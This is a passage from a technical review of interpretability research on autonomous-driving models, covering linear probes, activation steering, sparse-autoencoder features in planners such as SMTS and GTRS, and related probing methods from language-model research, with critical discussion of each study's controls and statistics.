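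The models responded more to the road users that people considered relevant. Deleting those changed the error by 14.5 centimetres on average, compared with 5.1 centimetres for deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones. Deleting all the irrelevant ones, a much larger group, changed it by 13.1 centimetres.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest that scenes with few road users may be too rare in the training data. They also suggest that the models use other vehicles to infer where the road is, even though the input includes a detailed map. Some forecasts broke the rules of the mapped road after the deletions. Reliance on other vehicles could also explain why the policies in Jeon and colleagues' experiment left the road more often when driving alone, although neither study tests the link. A feature that responds to the presence of a vehicle might then partly indicate where the ground is drivable,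 as parked cars may have done for PilotNet. Probing for vehicle positions couldn't show whether a policy also uses the feature in this way.

Jeon and colleagues measured driving in a simulator, but their random removal also deleted vehicles that matter, so the right path may have changed. Roelofs and colleagues kept the right answer fixed but measured only forecasts. They also found that deleting stationary road users at random during training was a partial remedy. For one version of MultiPath++, this reduced the average change in error from 22.6 to 18.3 centimetres.

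### The last second before a collision

Jeon and colleagues also used their probes on the seconds before crashes, comparing the probability assigned to each grid cell shortly before a collision with that cell's average over whole episodes. If a policy had anticipated the danger, cells near the other vehicle should have stood out three or four seconds beforehand. In BC, the pattern was faint and scattered until the last second (ten time steps), when the cells close to the ego vehicle stood out. RL showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too few cases to include. Stopping from 50 km/h takes nearly two seconds of full braking, so a signal in the final second usually comes too late.

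This comparison covers only collisions, so it leaves out cases where a policy anticipates a danger and avoids it, as often happens. Including near misses would show whether policies avoid collisions more often when the signal appears earlier. The analysis also has no raw-input baseline, so it can't show whether the input contained signs of danger any earlier. For example, if another car swerved one second before impact, even a careful driver might not have foreseen the collision.

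### Changing a forecast inside the network

To test whether the policies use these forecasts, Jeon and colleagues altered the forecast for another vehicle and checked whether the ego vehicle's plan changed too. Suppose that a car is driving alongside on the left, and the researchers want the network to represent it as about to cut in. They choose the cell $l$ in front of the ego vehicle, average that cell's probe weights over the set of horizons $S$, and add the result to the other car's activation in an early layer:

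$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_l^s.$$

This is steering with strength $\alpha$, applied only to that car. All other activations in that layer, including the ego vehicle's, stay the same. The researchers then run the rest of the network and use another set of probes to read the ego vehicle's future positions from a later layer.

They did this in two kinds of scene. In "adaptiveness" cases, they placed another vehicle on the ego vehicle's decoded path and checked whether the plan adjusted to avoid it. In "recovery" cases, the probe had put the other vehicle in the wrong place, so they moved it to the correct place and checked whether the ego plan improved.

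| Network | Adaptiveness | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| RL | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The plan changed as intended in about six out of ten cases for each network. BC changed route in 20 of the 23 cases where it was meant to, but sped up in only 4 of 15. RL and SMART sped up more reliably, RL in 11 of 16 cases and SMART in 13 of 18.

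This is good evidence that changes to another vehicle's activation can affect the ego vehicle's, which the forecasting probes alone couldn't show. But the 60% rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often an arbitrary change of the same size would alter the plan. Jeon and colleagues describe a few recovery examples in which they moved the other vehicle to a random cell. In some, the plan stayed the same, and in one it began to zigzag, but they don't report a success rate for random cells. Adding random directions of the same length would also be a useful comparison, because even a random cell's probe weights carry information about vehicle positions.

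The researchers labelled 100 scenes per network and discarded unsuitable ones, so the results depend partly on their judgement of what a sensible response would be. Their conclusion that better predictions improve plans is based on just 34 recovery cases. All five RL cases succeeded, compared with 15 of the 29 for BC and SMART combined.

The grid is also coarse. A cell is about as wide as three lanes, so a plan could move over by a whole lane and stay in the same cell, while a tiny shift across a boundary could register as a change. Changes in speed are also hard to detect, because a car travelling at 10 metres per second that speeds up by 20% gains only 8 metres in four seconds. This may explain some of BC's apparent failures to speed up, although RL and SMART did better on the same grid.

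The most serious limitation is that the "plan" is itself decoded by a probe. BC and RL output only the next movement, and nothing requires them to compute a four-second route internally. The ego probe may pick up anything in the later layer that correlates with where the car ends up, and the output may depend on other parts of that layer. Jeon and colleagues measured the reduction in collisions on decoded paths, not in driving. They already had a simulator, so a stronger test would be to apply the change while the policy drives and count collisions.

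### What a probe can establish

Many of these problems affect probes in general, and language model researchers have debated them for years. Their experiments are about grammar, but their arguments also apply to driving.

Subtracting a baseline score can hide what a layer contributes. As Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing*, a layer might contain only the part of a property that the baseline lacks. Imagine a driving layer that encodes unexpected movements, such as a car starting to swerve, but not ordinary motion. It would do worse than the raw input on most vehicles, so its gain would be negative even though it contained very useful information. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the probe the baseline $B$ and the activation $\phi$ together, and subtract its score with the baseline alone:

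$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0]).$$

They applied conditional probing to the language model RoBERTa, in which information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in later layers. Only the part already available in the input layer faded, while the rest persisted much deeper into the network. Jeon and colleagues found that other vehicles' movements were slightly easier to read from BC's early layer than from its late one, and concluded that BC gradually discards the information. Conditional probing might show that BC keeps the part that isn't in the input. The same might be true of RL, whose gain at four seconds was negative.

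A probe may also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving each word in a vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely changed its accuracy on real tags (97.3%) but raised it to 92.8% on random ones, so selectivity fell to 4.5.

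Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language model ELMo than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes the word easier to recognise.

Jeon and colleagues' probes are linear and have only about 8,000 weights for up to 140 million examples, so they can't have memorised individual vehicles. One useful control would still be to assign a random target cell to each cell a vehicle can currently occupy, then train a probe to predict the target from the vehicle's activation. If this probe did as well as the real one, the real one might also be relying mainly on where the vehicle is now.

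*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks reward pure memorisation and don't resemble natural language, in which a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. It reports a method that scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test indicated the opposite. A low selectivity score is therefore best treated as inconclusive, and Barez and colleagues likewise say that it leaves open whether the probe relied on spurious features.

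Random labels don't reveal whether a probe relies on something that merely correlates with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider an activation with some parts $z_p$ that depend on the concept and others, $z_m$, that depend on something else. Even if $z_p$ alone is enough for perfect accuracy, a linear probe trained to separate the classes by the widest possible margin can learn

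$$c(z) = w_p \cdot z_p + w_m \cdot z_m, \qquad w_m \neq 0.$$

They prove that this happens when $z_m$ also separates the examples closest to the boundary, because using it widens the margin.

Correlations like this are common in traffic. A vehicle that will be directly ahead in two seconds is usually in the ego vehicle's lane already, and the ego vehicle is usually following it. The probe weights for that cell may reflect these cues as well as the vehicle's future position. When Jeon and colleagues added the weights to another car's activation, they may have changed more than its forecast position, and the ego plan may have responded to the other changes. Testing the probe on scenes where these cues do not occur together, such as when a car is about to cut in from another lane, would help to separate them.

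Even a probe that isolates the right concept shows only that the information is present. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed such information from the language model BERT to test whether the model uses it. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did little better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT predicted words.

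Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information hardly affected word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Removing broad part-of-speech information, which probes decoded with 92% accuracy, reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from the specific directions removed. Across six grammatical properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal.

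This method still depends on the probe. Kumar and colleagues show that if the probe's direction includes a correlated feature, removing it damages that feature too, so performance can fall even in a network that never used the concept. The result also depends on the removal method. In two of the three cases in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random removal harmed the model more than the original amnesic method did, which leaves no evidence that the model used the property. This didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE, two more precise methods. Random controls also vary from one draw to the next, so *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses both random labels and random directions, and scales results by the spread of each control.

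A similar test for driving would remove a vehicle's forecast position from BC's activations, let the policy drive in the simulator, and compare its collisions with those after removing random directions. But the vehicle's current position and speed might remain, and later layers could use them to compute the forecast again. Elazar and colleagues saw this kind of recovery in BERT. After they removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

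## Unlabelled features in a single-camera planner

Every probe described so far tested for something chosen beforehand, such as a hazard, a speed class or a grid cell. Gagvani and colleagues instead trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the small planner described at the beginning, which they call the Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS), and only then examined how the resulting features related to driving. To their knowledge, nobody had done this for an end-to-end driving policy, although Motzkus and Bernhard had published an SAE study of such planners about three months earlier, in July 2026.

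SMTS suits this kind of study because the scene can affect the path only through the planner's query vector. The query begins as a projection of 99 numbers, of which 96 give the ego vehicle's position, velocity and acceleration over the past four seconds and three encode the route intent. The planner generates 50 five-second candidate paths from the final query. A scorer estimates each candidate's average displacement error (ADE), which is its mean distance from the path the car actually took, and the planner picks the candidate with the lowest estimate.

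SMTS was trained on 250,000 frames from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult situations selected from millions of miles of driving. Its ADE on the validation set was 1.40 metres, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three similar planners. The features therefore come from a small but competent planner.

### Four clusters of features

Gagvani and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of the four blocks and concentrated on the last one. Its dictionary has 384 features, one for each dimension of the activation, and 24 of them can be active at once. Dictionaries are usually larger than this. If the query stores more than 384 features, some of them must share a unit or go missing. They also used only one random seed, so nobody knows which features would reappear in a second run.

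To find structure among the features, they first dropped those that fired on fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of the validation frames, which left 258. They then computed the correlation between the on-off records of each pair of features across the frames, and linked every pair with a correlation of at least 0.35. Groups of three or more features connected by these links, either directly or through other features, formed clusters.

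The procedure gave four clusters containing 161 features in total. The speed and braking columns show how many standard deviations the 50 frames that activated each cluster most strongly were from the validation average.

| Cluster | Features | Route intent in top 50 frames | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow straight driving | 64 | Straight (all) | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| Slow left turn | 36 | Left (all) | −1.07 | +2.00 |
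| Fast straight driving | 34 | Straight (all) | +0.98 | −0.30 |
| Slow right turn | 27 | Right (all) | −1.04 | +1.12 |

The clusters don't depend much on the details of the method. A threshold of 0.40 kept all four, though smaller, and added two clusters of three features each, but a threshold of 0.20 merged 238 features into one. A different algorithm, which needs no threshold, put 94.3% of the features in the same groups.

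For the main test, the researchers assigned each validation frame to the cluster with the highest average activation and gave each cluster the route intent most common among its frames. This recovered the intent of 98.3% of frames. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns.

The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "straight" would score about 85%. Xu and colleagues report that left and right turns are about equally common in the dataset, so the three accuracies imply that around 85% of the validation frames are labelled "straight".

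More importantly, the planner receives the route intent as an input. A baseline that read the three numbers encoding it would score 100%, slightly better than the clusters. The same is true of speed, which is part of the ego vehicle's recorded motion. These two inputs remain prominent in the query after four blocks of processing, and the SAE's features divide along the same lines. The result doesn't show that the planner learned to detect turning or speed from the camera.

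Keeping the route intent helps the planner make its predictions. Xu and colleagues derived the intent from the route that the car drove over the next ten seconds, and SMTS has to predict the first five of those seconds, so the intent already contains part of the answer.

A useful comparison would be to train an SAE on the initial query, before the planner has used the image, and cluster its features in the same way. If the same four clusters appeared, they would reflect the planner's inputs and the mix of situations in the recordings. Braun, Taylor and colleagues warn more generally, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, that SAEs may learn more about the structure of a dataset than about the network's computation.

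### Why no cluster is an object

"Slow left turn" is a recognisable driving situation, but it combines an instruction from the route planner with a state of the car. None of the clusters corresponds to a red light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, partly because Gagvani and colleagues named each cluster by the most common route intent in its top 50 frames and whether the average speed in those frames was above or below the mean. This rule allows only six names, so a cluster of features for pedestrians at crossings would also have been named something like "slow straight driving".

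Those 50 frames may not be very diverse, either. The validation set contains 106,360 frames from 479 recordings, or about 220 from each, and the cameras recorded ten frames per second. All 50 could come from five seconds of a single drive, in which the route intent would hardly change.

Clustering by co-activation also tends to hide features that detect specific objects. Red lights, brake lights and pedestrians on a crossing all tend to appear when the car is slow or stationary. If each had its own features, many of those features would activate together and fall into the same cluster. The 64 features for slow straight driving could include some good object detectors, but a single label for the whole cluster would not distinguish them.

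The frequency filter also removes the 125 features that fired on fewer than 0.5% of frames. Of these, 44 never fired on the validation set and 81 fired rarely. The filter makes sense statistically, since rare events don't give reliable correlations. But many of the things people name in a road scene are rare, and a feature that responded only to ambulances or level crossings would probably have been among the 81.

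Object features may also exist elsewhere in SMTS. The SAE analyses only the query, whereas the image enters the planner as 1,024 vectors, one for each patch. The vector for a patch that shows a red light might contain a clear "red light" feature even if the query receives only something like "prepare to stop". Object features might also appear in the queries of earlier blocks, which have gone through less of the processing that turns the scene into a plan.

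### How much comes from the camera

Since the query begins with route intent and past motion, its features might have had little to do with the image. To test this, Gagvani and colleagues ran the planner on 9,000 validation images, each with all three route intents and two artificial histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in the features' activations among image, route intent and past motion.

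The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variance, the route intent for 26.1% and the ego history for 24.0%. Combinations of intent and history accounted for another 16.9%. The remaining 18.5% came from interactions in which the effect of the image depended on the intent (7.2%), the history (6.9%) or both (4.4%).

So about a third of the variation depends at least partly on the image, and the rest would be the same whatever the camera showed. The features therefore do not merely copy the non-visual inputs. The interactions are also what one would expect from a planner, since an oncoming car matters more when the ego vehicle is about to turn left across its path.

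These percentages depend on the experiment's design. The three intents appeared equally often, although most driving is straight, and the two histories differed sharply. Both choices probably increase the non-visual share. Many of the combinations were also unnatural, such as a stationary history with a picture taken at speed. Some of the interaction may come from the SAE, because it allows only 24 active features. A change in the image that strengthens one feature may push out another, even when the underlying changes in the query are additive.

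The shares are also totals over all 384 features, so they don't show whether many features depend partly on the image or a few depend on it almost entirely. A breakdown by feature would show which ones to check for scene concepts. Even then, a feature that depends on the image could depend on brightness, road width or buildings rather than lights or pedestrians.

### Adding a red light to the picture

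Gagvani and colleagues edited the camera images to connect features with particular objects, leaving the route intent and past motion unchanged. An object detector listed the objects in each image. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then proposed one suitable edit, and an image generator made it. The researchers ran the planner on the original and edited images and recorded how much each feature changed relative to its normal variation.

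They processed 1,000 validation frames and obtained 615 edited images. The main analysis used four types of edit: 193 green lights turned red, 95 red lights turned green, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. The other 136 edits included added traffic lights, yellow lights turned green, and removed signs and pedestrians.

In one example, turning green lights red changed the planned path from driving ahead to a full stop and strongly changed a small set of features. Adding a stop sign in another scene shortened the path and changed a different set. Because the car's past motion stayed the same, the planner can't have inferred the red light from the car already slowing down. That possibility was a serious weakness of the red-light probe in Xiao and colleagues' study.

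It is harder to say what the changed features represent. The planner generates its paths from the last query, so any edit that makes the car stop must change that query. A feature that rises when the light turns red might therefore represent the red light or the decision to brake. Comparing edits would help separate the two. A feature that responds equally to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians probably represents something like "stop here", while one that responds only to red lights is a better candidate for the scene concept. Adding a red light for a neighbouring lane would be even more informative, because the light would be visible but the right plan wouldn't change.

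The edits are a source of error. In one case, the image generator put a stop sign in an odd place, distorted the scene and deleted parked cars. In another, it added a pedestrian on the pavement, well away from the car's path. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which tests how people and vision-language models describe edited photographs, acknowledges that a generator may alter parts of the image outside the intended region. It repeats the edits with a very different generator to check the results. Gagvani and colleagues used only one generator. They could also have had it reproduce each picture unchanged, to see how much the features respond to the editing process alone.

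The list of permitted edits is a deeper limitation, because all ten concern traffic lights, pedestrians or stop signs. No edit adds or removes a vehicle, so the test doesn't cover the car ahead, which the ego vehicle has to respond to more often than to any sign. A test with a fixed list of edits can also only confirm concepts that somebody has already named. A feature that tracks wet asphalt or the width of the gap between parked cars would look unresponsive, because none of the ten edits deliberately changes either. If the image generator happened to darken the road while adding a red light, the wet-asphalt feature might even look like a red-light detector.

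Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used a much wider set of edits. They studied Alpamayo 1, a large driving model that combines a vision-language model with a component that generates paths. In 210 street scenes, they removed each object a detector had found, one at a time, and measured how far the average predicted path moved. Removing a traffic light moved it by 0.48 metres on average, compared with 0.46 metres for a person and 0.35 metres for a car.

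The researchers hadn't decided in advance which objects should matter, and some of the resulting rankings were odd. In one scene, the most influential object was one the detector had labelled a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path. But when the researchers repeated the test with three random seeds, only about 40% of the top three objects stayed in the top three. Alpamayo 1 samples its paths at random, so many of the odd rankings may be noise.

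Even this test depends on the detector's set of labels, and it can't remove low sun, a bend in the road or an empty space. To find unlabelled features, researchers need to start from the features themselves. For example, they could cover each part of an image in turn, record which parts change a feature's activation when covered, and check whether those parts have anything in common that a person would recognise.

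### What a feature accompanies and what it does

Gagvani and colleagues also steered the features directly. They increased one feature's activation $z_i$ according to

$$z_i' = \max(0,\; z_i + \alpha s_i), \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\, 0.5,\, 1,\, 2\},$$

where $s_i$ is a step based on how much the feature normally varies when it is active. They then converted the altered code back into a query and ran the rest of the planner. For each feature, they used the 64 validation frames in which it was naturally most active.

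Some features controlled the planned path reliably. Raising feature 137 increased average braking by 0.7 standard deviations. Braking increased in all 64 frames, and it nearly always rose steadily with $\alpha$. Feature 326 moved the end of the path sideways with similar reliability. Curvature was harder to control, and the best feature for it, 118, had a consistent effect in only 64% of frames. These are the strongest of the 340 features tested, so typical ones have weaker effects.

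The strongest features aren't in the clusters whose names would suggest them. Feature 137, the best one for braking, is in the cluster for fast straight driving, whose top frames show slightly less braking than average. Features 326 and 118, the best ones for sideways movement and curvature, aren't in any cluster, including the two for turning. Someone who used the cluster names to choose features for making the car brake or turn would have picked the wrong ones.

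Feature 137 may represent "slow down from speed". Such a feature would fire mostly in fast scenes, because a car has to be moving before it can brake. Its cluster's name doesn't suggest slowing, and the researchers saw the connection only when they raised the feature.

For each feature, they then compared how it responded when an edit gave the car a reason to stop (a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian) with how braking changed when they raised the feature themselves. If the features that respond to a red light are the ones that make the car brake, the two measurements should agree. The measurements had the same sign in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.172.

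This is weak support for the claim that visually responsive features tend to have the expected effect. A correlation of 0.172 means one measurement accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Distinguishing a correlation of that size from zero by the usual standard would take around 130 independent cases, and these cases aren't fully independent, because one feature can respond to several edits. The 61% is also hard to interpret without knowing the chance rate, which may not be 50%. If 70% of the features responded positively to the edits and 70% increased braking when raised, 58% would agree even if the two properties were unrelated.

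In the main comparison, the researchers averaged only over the edits they counted as successful. If they judged success partly by the planned path, the agreement may be higher than it would be over all edits.

In an appendix, Gagvani and colleagues report a larger comparison that doesn't rely on edited images. For 270 features, they measured how strongly each feature's activation correlated with five properties of the planner's output in ordinary validation frames. They compared these natural correlations with the effects of raising the same features. "Score margin" is the difference in score between the best and second-best candidate paths, and "proposal spread" is how widely the 50 candidates differ. The rank correlation compares only the order of the features, so a few extreme ones affect it less.

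| Output property | Correlation | Rank correlation | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | 0.686 | 0.349 | 59.7% |
| Braking | 0.434 | 0.368 | 56.7% |
| Proposal spread | 0.231 | 0.352 | 61.5% |
| Score margin | 0.233 | 0.283 | 58.1% |
| Curvature | −0.289 | −0.025 | 40.3% |

Sideways displacement shows the best agreement, but its rank correlation is only half its ordinary correlation, which suggests that a few features with large effects produce much of the result. For braking, a feature's natural correlation predicts the direction of its effect only slightly better than chance.

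For curvature, the relationship is reversed. Features that are more active when the planned path is more curved tend to make the path straighter when raised. If the signs were random, 40.3% or less would be very unlikely among 270 independent features, so this probably isn't chance. Gagvani and colleagues attribute it to the numerical sensitivity of their curvature measure, which averages

$$\frac{|\phi_\tau - \phi_{\tau-1}|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|\Delta p_\tau\| + \|\Delta p_{\tau-1}\|\big) + \epsilon}$$

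over the path. Here $\phi_\tau$ is the direction of travel at step $\tau$, $\Delta p_\tau$ is the movement in that step, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. When the car hardly moves, the denominator is close to zero and a tiny change of direction counts as a sharp curve. The features for turning fire mostly in slow scenes. If raising one of them makes the car complete its turn instead of creeping forward, the measured curvature could fall even though the car turns more. Measuring the total change in direction would avoid this problem.

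Language models show a similar gap between what activates a feature and what the feature does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features in two models an input score and an output score. The input score measured whether a feature fired on the words it was linked to, and the output score measured whether raising the feature made the model more likely to produce those words. Few features scored high on both. One feature fired on the word "primary", but raising it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase. Steering worked two to three times better when the researchers discarded features with low output scores.

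When a feature fires and what it does to the output can be related but different. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature that fires on currency terms and makes words such as "Somalia" and "Mexican" more likely. A comparable driving feature would fire on brake lights ahead and move the path towards the next lane. "Brake lights" would accurately describe when it fires, but an engineer who expected it to slow the car would be wrong.

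Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores were concentrated in the early layers and those with high output scores in the late ones. If driving networks are similar, the last block of SMTS is more likely to contain features that control the path than features that detect objects. This would fit the strong steering effects and the lack of object clusters.

Some of the disagreement in SMTS may also come from how the researchers steered. They changed one feature at a time, whereas editing an image changes many at once. They also raised each feature only in frames where it was already very active, and raising it from zero may have a different effect. To test more directly whether the planner's response to a red light depends on the features that a red-light edit raises, researchers could lower those features and see whether the car then drives on.

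### A better choice among the candidates

In a final experiment, Gagvani and colleagues used the features to improve the planner. SMTS often generates a better path than the one it selects. Ranked by true error, the selected path came 16.7th out of 50 candidates on average. They therefore trained a small additional network, an adapter, to predict the scorer's mistakes and correct the scores, leaving the candidates unchanged. For each candidate, the adapter receives the path, its original score and the SAE's features for the scene.

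The adapter reduced ADE by 3.44% and improved the average rank of the selected path to 15.6. The ADE reduction was smaller in two controls. It was 2.74% when the adapter received the original query activation instead of the SAE features, and 2.86% when it received the output of a new encoder with the same structure as the SAE's, trained from random weights along with the adapter.

The controls make this a fairer test than most of the others, but the SAE adds little beyond them. The full improvement is about 5 centimetres on an ADE of 1.40 metres, and the advantage over the better control is about 8 millimetres. Without repeated training runs, it isn't clear that a difference this small would recur. A further control that gave the adapter only the path and its score would show how much of the gain requires any information about the scene.

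The SAE computes its features from the query activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. At most, they present the same information in a form that the adapter can use more easily, as Gagvani and colleagues write in their main text. This benefit is reasonable, but it has little bearing on whether the features match scene concepts, because the adapter could do just as well with features that no person could name.

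A lower ADE doesn't guarantee better driving, either. For Xu and colleagues' dataset, trained raters scored three possible paths in each critical situation from 0 to 10. A planner gets a rated path's score if it stays close to that path, and a lower score if it strays. Among 19 planners, this score was only mildly related to ADE, and one planner with a very low ADE scored below most of the others. In *CADET*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) removed a planner's reliance on objects that couldn't physically affect the car, and its displacement error stayed the same. It would therefore be useful to know how the adapter affects the planner's score based on the raters' judgments.

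Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one front-camera planner, that imperfect edits may have distorted the feature responses, and that some visually responsive features don't have a clear effect on braking. They also note that all their tests were open-loop, which matters especially for steering. If raising feature 137 made a real car brake, the lower speed would enter the query a quarter of a second later as part of the car's recent motion. Past motion strongly influences the features, so many of them would then change too, and the effect measured on a single plan might grow, fade or reverse over the following seconds.

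## Several features for one car ahead

None of the clusters that Gagvani and colleagues found in SMTS corresponded to an object. Motzkus and Bernhard had more success with objects in two other planners, GTRS and iPad. They found several features for the car directly ahead of the ego vehicle, but drivers wouldn't make all the distinctions between these features.

Both planners use trajectory scoring. GTRS scores a fixed vocabulary of 8,192 paths, plus 100 that a generator proposes for each scene (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*). It has a separate output head for each part of the score, such as avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and making progress. The planner in *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of rough paths, refines them over several rounds using image features from around each path,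 and predicts one overall score per path.

Motzkus and Bernhard placed their SAEs directly before the scoring component because the activation there should summarise everything the planner has taken from its inputs, and because the scores depend directly on it. Each candidate path has its own activation at this point, whereas SMTS has one query for the whole scene. A feature can therefore be active for one path but not for another in the same scene. This makes features harder to name, because a feature that seems to respond to a car may actually respond to paths that lead towards a car.

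### Naming the features

To name a feature, Motzkus and Bernhard first looked for common elements in the scenes where it was most active. They also ranked scenes by attribution, an estimate of how much the feature contributed to the score of the chosen path. The two rankings can differ a lot. In one scene, the planner chose to drive straight on. Feature 162, which they link to yellow road markings at left turns, was highly active there but had a negative attribution. They take this to mean that the planner had detected that a left turn was possible and scored it lower.

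They then clustered features that tended to fire in the same scenes, so that they could name whole groups. One group fired at intersections and lane markings, another when the ego vehicle was following other road users, and a third on straight roads. These names are closer to scene concepts than those in SMTS, partly because people chose them by looking at pictures instead of applying a fixed rule about speed and route intent. But the names also depend more on the viewer's judgement. The researchers didn't compare the features with labels, so nobody knows how often a "following" feature fires with no vehicle ahead, or how often it fails to fire when there is one.

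Relevance maps provided a third source of evidence. The method starts from the score of the chosen path and divides it among the units of the layer before, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i = R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

Here $R$ is the relevance to be divided and $c_i$ is the contribution of unit $i$, its activation multiplied by its weight. At the SAE, Motzkus and Bernhard set the relevance of every feature except one to zero, then propagated the remaining relevance back to the camera image. The resulting map shows which pixels contributed to the score through that feature.

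They warn that these maps can mislead. A feature may depend on the composition of the whole scene, on lighting or weather, or on everything except a particular object, and a heat map shows none of these well. A feature may also depend on the ego vehicle's speed, which isn't in the image. In GTRS, the convolutional layers of the image network also tend to produce high relevance in the centre of the image, whatever the feature represents.

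The fourth method was to remove an input and check which features changed. Removing iPad's rear camera changed none of them, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. So iPad can't have a camera-based feature for a car approaching from behind, although human drivers check their mirrors for one. The scoring rule may explain this, because it penalises only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault, which presumably excludes most cases where another car hits it from behind.

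### The car ahead

Several GTRS features fired for a car in front of the ego vehicle. According to Motzkus and Bernhard, these features differed in their sensitivity to the car's distance, type and colour. Feature 38 also depended on the road layout.

A driver would recognise some of these distinctions. Drivers respond differently to a car 5 metres ahead than to one 50 metres ahead, and a lorry blocks more of their view than a small car does. If one feature fires for near cars and another for distant ones, the network may just be using finer categories than the label "lead vehicle".

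Colour is harder to explain, since it has almost no bearing on how to follow a car. Repetition in the data may explain it. NAVSIM, the benchmark that supplied the scenes, keeps two frames per second and often includes several from the same drive. If the ego vehicle spent half a minute behind a white van, a feature's strongest examples could all show that van, and the feature would seem sensitive to white vans. The researchers knew of this risk and tried to choose an SAE that didn't memorise individual recordings.

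An earlier study by the same group, *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), had already encountered both problems. The group trained an SAE with 49,152 units on a small version of the Wayformer forecaster, and 26,999 of the units fired at least once. One unit seemed specific to a single traffic scenario. Another, unit 6958, fired most strongly for left turns, and raising its activation shifted forecasts in randomly chosen scenes to the left. It also belonged to a group of highly correlated units, so Motzkus and colleagues suggested that several units may encode different aspects of a left turn.

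Features 191 and 170 in GTRS both respond to road users ahead, but in the scene that Motzkus and Bernhard examined, their relevance maps highlighted the same car in different halves of the input image. The researchers explain that the left and right halves show the scene at two time steps. One feature would then represent the car as it is now, and the other the car a moment earlier.

Drivers have no separate concept for the earlier position of the car ahead, but a planner could use it to estimate the car's speed, which a single picture doesn't show. It is a little surprising that the earlier and current positions are still separate just before scoring, when the network might already have combined them into an estimate of speed. Researchers could test whether the network combines them by enlarging the car in only one half of the image, which would imitate a car getting closer or further away,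 and checking how the predicted collision scores change.

The two-picture input is uncertain. Li and colleagues describe an image stitched from three front-facing cameras and don't mention a second time step. The same car is unlikely to appear twice in such an image, so Motzkus and Bernhard probably used a modified version of GTRS. Their evidence for a division by time also comes from relevance maps of a single scene, a kind of evidence they warn about themselves.

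### From the car ahead to the traffic-light score

To find out how the car-ahead features affect scoring, Motzkus and Bernhard built a circuit, which here means a map of the links between features and output heads. They first used gradients to estimate the influence of every feature on every head. For the most promising features, they then measured it directly by ablating each one in turn. Finally, they kept the link from feature $i$ to head $h$ if its influence $I_{h,i}$ was large enough compared with the strongest influence on the same head:

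$$\frac{I_{h,i}}{\max_{i'} I_{h,i'}} > \tau.$$

They applied this to the cluster of car-ahead features, using the ten scenes in which each feature was most active. Every head depended on features in the cluster, including the heads for lane keeping and traffic lights. They found most of these links reasonable, because the car ahead limits how far the ego vehicle can go, and the path of the car ahead shows where the road is safe to drive on. The features differed in which heads they influenced, with some contributing to many heads and others to only a few. Motzkus and Bernhard interpret them as different, partly redundant representations of the same situation.

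The finding that every head is involved is weaker than it sounds because the threshold is relative. The strongest link to each head always passes, even if it is tiny. If the comparison was only among the car-ahead features, at least one of them would always be linked to each head. A threshold based on the effect of randomly chosen features would show which links are unusually strong. The measure also uses absolute changes, so a link doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the score.

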